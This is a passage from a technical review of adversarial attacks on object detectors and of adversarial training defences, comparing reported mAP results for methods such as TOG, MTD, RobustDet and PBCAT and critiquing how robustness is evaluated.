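|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.10 | 58.10 | – | 52.80 | 52.80 | – |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.30 | 25.80 | 56% | 45.00 | 21.70 | 59% |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.80 | 40.20 | 31% | 39.90 | 32.10 | 39% |
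| TOG, fabrication | 51.40 | 45.00 | 23% | 45.60 | 38.30 | 27% |
| EBAD, computed on the victim | 44.00 | 45.10 | 22% | 39.20 | 41.20 | 22% |
| EBAD, computed on both detectors | 44.40 | 45.00 | 23% | 42.40 | 42.40 | 20% |
| CAT, computed on both detectors | 54.40 | 48.40 | 17% | 48.10 | 44.30 | 16% |
| DPAttack | 46.80 | 46.50 | 20% | 45.00 | 45.00 | 15% |
| DPatch | 55.30 | 54.40 | 6% | 51.40 | 50.70 | 4% |

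Three of the percentages that Nguyen and colleagues report for ten iterations do not match their mAP values. They give 14.77% for fabrication on Faster R-CNN, which is the fall from YOLOv3's clean score of 52.80 to 45.00. They give 22.68% for DPAttack on YOLOv3, which would fit a clean score of 58.2, close to Faster R-CNN's. They probably used the wrong detector's clean score in both cases. They give 60.22% for untargeted TOG on YOLOv3, which should be 58.90% if the mAP value is right. All three errors remain in their April 2025 revision of the paper. The journal version appeared that May.

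DPAttack did slightly more damage to YOLOv3 than to Faster R-CNN according to the printed percentages, but correcting them with the mAP values reverses the order. The corrected result counts against the claim that two-stage detectors resist local changes better.

DPatch barely worked when Nguyen and colleagues limited it to ten iterations. It reduced mAP only slightly more than random noise at 10/255 over the whole image, which lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 5.85% and YOLOv3's by 2.84%. Ten iterations are far too few for DPatch, but Nguyen and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that a defence may detect thousands of queries. This makes sense for an attacker who has to query the victim model, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can train a patch in advance without querying it.

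None of EBAD's four results was better after ten iterations than after one, and three were worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the perturbation shrinks in later iterations, but the distortion they measured increased slightly, with the signal-to-noise ratio on Faster R-CNN falling from 32.05 to 31.83 decibels. Extra iterations need never weaken an attack, because the attacker can keep the best perturbation found so far.

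### Why TOG left 2.64% in one test and 25.80% in another

Untargeted TOG left Faster R-CNN with 2.64% mAP in 2020 but 25.80% in Nguyen and colleagues' test. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | Chow and colleagues, 2020 | Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset for Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
| Faster R-CNN's backbone | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| Budget | about 8/255 | 10/255 |
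| Iterations | 10 | 10 |
| Step size | about 2/255 in the first TOG paper | not stated |
| Code | the developers' own | rewritten from the paper |

The budget and the number of iterations cannot explain the gap, since the weaker result had the larger budget and as many iterations. The dataset cannot be the main cause for YOLOv3, because Chow and colleagues also attacked it on COCO. Their YOLOv3 had the same type of backbone as Nguyen and colleagues' and nearly the same clean score, but its score fell to 3.52% under attack, compared with 21.70% for Nguyen and colleagues. Chow and colleagues did not publish a COCO result for Faster R-CNN, so the dataset may have contributed to the gap for that detector, and the backbone may have too.

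The size of the perturbation is not the problem either. After ten iterations on Faster R-CNN, Nguyen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 32.13 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

255 × 10^(−32.13/20) ≈ 6.3 levels,

if the brightest pixel in each image is at or near 255. Chow and colleagues' distortion figure for the same attack works out at about 5 levels. Both versions therefore used a little under two thirds of their budget, but the newer one did far less damage with it. Either its changes pointed in worse directions or the two teams measured the damage differently.

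The difference may well come from the code. Nguyen and colleagues translated TOG from one software framework to another, following the paper's description as well as they could, and they warn that their results may differ from the originals. A mistake in the loss, an unsuitable step size, or a change of image size between computing the perturbation and testing it could weaken every version of the attack. Changing the image size also weakened TOG in Chow and colleagues' own tests. None of these explanations has been tested.

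The results for TOG's three versions on YOLOv3 and COCO offer another clue.

| Attack | mAP in 2020 (%) | mAP in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.16 | 52.80 |
| Untargeted | 3.52 | 21.70 |
| Vanishing | 0.41 | 32.10 |
| Fabrication | 1.46 | 38.30 |

In the 2020 results, the vanishing attack lowered mAP the most and the untargeted attack the least. In the 2024 results, the untargeted attack lowered it the most. The later evaluation may have kept more low-scoring boxes, which could explain the difference. A vanishing attack that lowers scores without reordering the boxes would then reduce mAP only slightly, as would adding false boxes with low scores. An untargeted attack would reduce it more because it also corrupts labels and positions. This is only a guess, because the confidence thresholds used in the two evaluations are unclear.

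### How a weak attack flatters a detector

A detector's mAP under one attack is an upper limit on its mAP under the strongest attack with the same budget. In the 2024 results, YOLOv3 keeps 41% of its clean mAP under a white-box attack, but the 2020 attack left a very similar detector with 6.5%, despite a smaller budget. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to YOLOv3's robustness.

The same caution applies to Nguyen and colleagues' finding that stronger detectors, such as DETR, tend to be relatively robust. EBAD perturbations computed on DETR itself removed 8.01% of its mAP, while those computed on RetinaNet removed 8.81%. An attacker who has DETR's weights can also use RetinaNet's, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a transferred one. The white-box attack did worse here, so it cannot have found the most damaging perturbations, and the small loss is poor evidence that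 DETR is robust.

### What a sound test reports

These problems suggest what a test of a detector's robustness should report:

- Results at several numbers of iterations. If mAP is still falling at the last one, the attack has not finished. Untargeted TOG went from 48.30% to 25.80% on Faster R-CNN between one iteration and ten, and more iterations might have lowered it further.
- The number of random starting points for PGD. Because mAP describes a whole test set, the tester should keep the perturbation with the highest attack loss for each image and compute mAP once at the end.
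- The IoU threshold and the confidence threshold, with results at more than one confidence threshold if possible.
- A control of the same size, such as random noise for a full-image attack or a plain patch for a patch attack.
- For a defended detector, an attack adapted to the defence, which means that the attacker knows how the defence works and includes it when computing the perturbation.

Shared test platforms make some of this easier. *DetectSec* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 attacks, 13 defences and 18 detectors, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that only two of the attacks were designed for detectors. The benchmark in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* supports three datasets and records each evaluation's attack type and settings. It also stores results, so researchers can compare new detectors with old ones without rerunning every evaluation. Its three attacks are general, so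 a tester would still need to adapt them to a particular defence.

How well a defence scores depends heavily on whether the attack is adapted to it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 patched images. They found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well. But randomness also makes gradients noisy, so an attack that averages over too few runs can make a random defence look better than it is.

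Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defence locates the patch, a common measure of patch defences, is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector. The average precision of the attacked object was a much better guide. It is not averaged over all 80 classes, which would hide an attack on one of them.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures whether a person wearing a patch escapes detection, instead of using average precision. This allows detectors to be compared with vision-language models, which often return a single box without a ranking. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, which detect whatever objects a text prompt names. These are the usual settings for each type, but they affect the comparison. If a patch lowers a person's score from 0.6 to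 0.4, the person escapes the first type of detector but not the second.

For vision-language models, the framework also counts any malformed answer as a failure to detect the person. A model that often gives malformed answers would seem easy to fool even with a harmless patch, so the result needs to be compared with results on unpatched images.

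## Detectors trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training generates perturbed images that fool a detector during its training, and trains it to detect objects in them correctly. Detectors trained this way keep some of their accuracy under attacks that leave ordinary detectors with almost none, but most are less accurate on clean images.

### An attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems, and the detector version only swaps in a detection loss:

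min_θ E [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), O) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the detector, O for the true boxes and labels, and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the budget, much like TOG's untargeted attack. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to start again for each batch of images, so ten steps of PGD add ten passes through the detector to every weight update.

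### Which loss the inner attack should raise

A detector's loss has a classification part and a localization part, and the inner attack can raise either one or their sum. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the two parts on SSD, pixel value by pixel value, and found that they differed in size and partly in direction. They also computed adversarial examples with each part of the loss, starting from many random points around one image, and the two groups overlapped only in part. They show both results as plots but report no number for the size of the conflict between the two parts.

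Suppose that raising one pixel value by one level changes the classification loss by 0.6 and the localization loss by −0.3, and that raising a second pixel value by one level changes them by −0.2 and 0.4. An attack can move each value one level up or down, and the table shows the effect of following each loss's gradient.

| Step follows the gradient of | Classification loss | Localization loss | Total |
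|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | +0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Localization | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| The sum of both | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 |

Zhang and Wang's method, multi-task domain training (MTD), takes one full-budget step on each of the two losses separately and trains on whichever resulting image has the higher total loss. In this example it would choose the classification step, even though a step on the summed loss raises the total five times as much. MTD's training images are therefore not the strongest available, as measured by total loss. According to Zhang and Wang, the method's advantage is that the two losses do not interfere with each other while the attack computes an image.

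They trained SSD on PASCAL VOC with each option, using a perturbation budget of 8 levels out of 255. The table gives the mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Loss raised during training | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
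| Localization | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD gave the best overall result but lowered clean mAP by 24 points. DAG still removed about 40% of the remaining mAP. RAP removed only 6%, so a test with RAP alone would make the detector look far more robust than it is. This problem affects Zhang and Wang's COCO results, which use only RAP. On COCO, their hardened YOLOv3 scored 24.0% on clean images and 21.5% under RAP.

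*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that attacking the total loss during training gave about the same results as attacking the classification loss alone, or worse ones.

### Balancing the classes

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, object to MTD because an image computed from one loss may not damage both tasks. They attack both losses together but stop any single object or class from dominating the sum. Their loss for an image with C classes is

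L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j [ min(ℓ_class, 6) + min(ℓ_box, 6) ],

where n_c is the number of candidate boxes matched to class c, the inner sum runs over those boxes, and ℓ_class and ℓ_box are the two losses of box j. If nine boxes match people and one matches a dog, a plain average gives the people 90% of the weight, whereas this loss gives each class half. The cap of 6 takes effect once the probability of the true class falls below about 0.25%. Beyond that point the box has no gradient, so the attack turns to boxes that the detector still gets right.

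In a simpler version without class weights, adding the cap raised SSD's mAP under a ten-step classification attack from 17.3% to 21.8%, but lowered its mAP on clean images from 46.9% to 43.0%.

Class weighting helped only where images contained many classes. On PASCAL VOC, the class-aware detector scored 51.3% on clean images and 22.4% under attack, slightly below a version that capped each object's loss without weighting the classes (51.8% and 22.9%). On COCO, the class-aware detector scored 23.7% and 14.2%, compared with 21.1% and 10.0% for the unweighted version and 45.1% and 3.0% for an ordinary SSD.

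### RobustDet and a smaller step size

Dong, Wei and Lin, in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), attributed the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict between learning clean and adversarial images. They took a detector hardened with MTD, trained it for a few more steps on one kind of image and measured its loss on the other. The loss rose for most images, and it rose more when the detector was trained on adversarial images and tested on clean ones.

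Their detector, RobustDet, therefore processes clean and adversarial images with different filters. A small network, the discriminator, takes the image and outputs weights for mixing several groups of convolution filters. Clean images can then get filters suited to them, and RobustDet scored about as well on these images as an ordinary SSD. Dong, Wei and Lin also claimed 41.5% mAP under the classification attack.

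In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu found that earlier tests of hardened detectors had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget of 8 levels. Starting from the clean image, such an attack can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or 8 levels, while an attack with steps of 2 can also reach values in between. They attacked the published RobustDet weights at the same budget, changing only the step size. Twenty steps of 2 left RobustDet with 0.7% mAP, less than the 1.3% of an ordinary SSD.

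Li, Chen and Hu traced RobustDet's failure to its discriminator, which worked against large changes but missed several small ones. They adapted their attack to the defence by following the gradient through the entire detector, including the discriminator. RobustDet did score high on clean images, but it provided no measurable protection.

They also retrained detectors with the other two methods and, for comparison, with the plain sum of the losses. The table gives mAP in per cent on PASCAL VOC, where "attacked" means under their 20-step attack on the classification loss.

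| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| Class-aware | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Sum of both losses | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – |

In this test, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Zhang and Wang had found the sum far worse than MTD, but they trained from scratch, whereas Li, Chen and Hu started from detectors already trained on clean images. This difference may explain the disagreement. The test result also means that the gradient conflict, though real, does not necessarily make training on the sum fail.

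### Starting from a robust backbone

The choice of pretrained backbone had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. Detectors usually start with a backbone trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. Li, Chen and Hu instead started with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, then adversarially trained the whole detector. With the plain sum of losses, Faster R-CNN rose from 58.5% to 69.7% on clean images and from 19.0% to 32.2% under attack. SSD gained less, reaching 58.2% on clean images and 25.2% under attack.

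The backbone keeps its robustness only if detector training changes it slowly. Li, Chen and Hu used the AdamW optimizer and gave the backbone a tenth of the detector's learning rate. At the full rate, Faster R-CNN scored only 54.2% on clean images and 21.2% under attack, barely better than with a backbone trained on clean images. Freezing the backbone completely gave 64.5% and 30.0%. Training for ten times as long without a robust backbone did not match the results of training with one.

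On COCO, they halved the budget to 4 levels and compared three detector designs, including FCOS, a single-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer. All three used ResNet-50. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Ordinary: clean / attacked | Hardened, usual backbone | Hardened, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
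| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The three designs scored within three points of one another. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone that is also more robust as a classifier, raised Faster R-CNN to 55.4% on clean images and 32.4% under attack. Small objects remained a weakness. On COCO's stricter averaged measure, the hardened Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 scored 15.0% on them in clean images and 5.6% under attack.

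Perturbations also transferred between these hardened detectors. The white-box attack cut DN-DETR with ResNet-50 from 49.1% to 27.7%. Perturbations computed on the hardened Faster R-CNN and FCOS with the same backbone cut it to about 34%, and those from detectors with ConvNeXt-T cut it to between 35% and 36%. An attacker with a different hardened detector could therefore cause more than 60% of the white-box drop.

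### The cost in time and clean accuracy

Li, Chen and Hu avoided ten extra passes per update by using free adversarial training. A single backward pass yields the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the method updates both at once. It repeats this several times on each batch and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. The total computation is then close to that of ordinary training, not counting the robust backbone. Training such a backbone takes three or four times as long as training an ordinary one, but several are publicly available.

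The number of repeats also controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked images. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, where ordinary training gives 80.4% on clean images and 0.1% on attacked images.

| Inner attack during training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Free, 2 repeats | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| Free, 4 repeats | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Free, 6 repeats | 64.7 | 31.1 |
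| PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 |

Training with two repeats lowered clean accuracy by less than 5 points and gave most of the gain in robustness. Going from two repeats to four lowered clean accuracy by another 6 points and raised robustness by 6.5. Six repeats gave lower clean accuracy and less robustness than four, and full PGD training did no better than the shortcut of using repeats.

Even the best of these detectors loses more than half of its clean mAP under a white-box attack, and a stronger attack might lower the scores further. Li, Chen and Hu used plain PGD because AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks on classifiers, was too slow for detectors and includes attacks designed only for classification.

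### Training against patches

Training a detector to withstand changes of 4 or 8 levels does not expose it to patches, whose pixels can take any value. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds patches to the training images. For about half of the objects, it picks a random square inside the bounding box, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most. On an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the full square measures 40 by 40, so the kept squares cover 8% of the box. Pixel values in these squares can change by up to 64 levels, and a second perturbation changes the whole image by up to 4.

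The patch's position varies because a detector trained with patches in a fixed position could learn to find an object's box from the patch. The method needs only one pass per update, however many objects the image contains, whereas patch training designed for classifiers would need more passes for each additional object.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it detected people. They recomputed every attack on the detector under test. The table gives average precision in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The patch is from Thys and colleagues and was tested on INRIA photographs. The two textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover most of a rendered person's clothing.

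| Training | Clean, INRIA | Patch | Clean, rendered | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Full-image perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training against full-image perturbations gave Faster R-CNN some protection against patches, but it lowered FCOS's average precision under a patch attack from 53.9% to 29.9%. Training FCOS with a version of PBCAT instead raised it to 58.0%.

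PBCAT probably gives some protection against full-image perturbations, since its training includes them, but Li and colleagues tested it only against patches and textures. Its protection against patches depends heavily on including full-image perturbations in training. Faster R-CNN trained on plain square patches alone scored 35.4% under the patch, slightly below the ordinary detector, and under 2% with either texture. Adding the full-image perturbation raised the score under the patch to 72.8%.

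PBCAT loses almost no clean accuracy in the table, but finding people in these images is easy. The detector in the middle row, released earlier by Li, Chen and Hu, loses only 0.3 points on INRIA, while the same kind of training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy by 13 points on COCO's 80 classes. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with full-image perturbations alone.

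Attacks made without access to the hardened detector's weights had little effect on it. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of patch computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The ordinary detector scored 31.7% and 54.4% against them, while the hardened one scored 90.9% and 86.3%.

### Current YOLO models

Li and colleagues left YOLO out because its recent versions use custom backbones, for which no adversarially trained weights were available. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO too, but someone would first have to train a robust backbone on ImageNet.

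Bayer, Becker and colleagues, in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), hardened YOLOv10 against adversarial patches. They computed a patch that hides people, trained the detector on images containing it, computed a new patch against the hardened detector, and continued for five rounds. Each round used one or three new patches, and each person in the training images had a 25% chance of carrying one. A higher share could teach the detector that the patch is part of a person, which would cause false detections.

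When each round used one new patch and no earlier ones, average precision for people on clean images stayed at 0.58 to 0.59 on COCO's averaged measure. Plain grey patches lowered it to 0.52, and Bayer and colleagues measured each attack by how much further it reduced the score. In this set-up, optimized patches lowered it by another 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Every hardened detector resisted the first round's patches better than the original YOLOv10 did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first.

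With three new patches per round, the detectors resisted patches from their own round but partly lost that resistance in the next round. Training on the patches from all earlier rounds prevented this loss. Bayer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector against such patches. Their tests used new patches computed on the hardened detectors, so the attacks were adapted to the defence.

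PBCAT's better results on Faster R-CNN are consistent with this conclusion. Bayer and colleagues trained on a few fixed patches, whereas PBCAT updates its patches throughout training, adds a perturbation over the whole image and starts from a robust backbone. Without the full-image perturbation, PBCAT did not resist patches either.

*AdROD* (2026) adversarially trains a small YOLO only as a baseline for a different defence. That defence trains a second network to turn random noise into changes to the detector's weights, so a system can run several different detectors instead of one hardened detector. Training this network on COCO took about ten hours on one graphics card.
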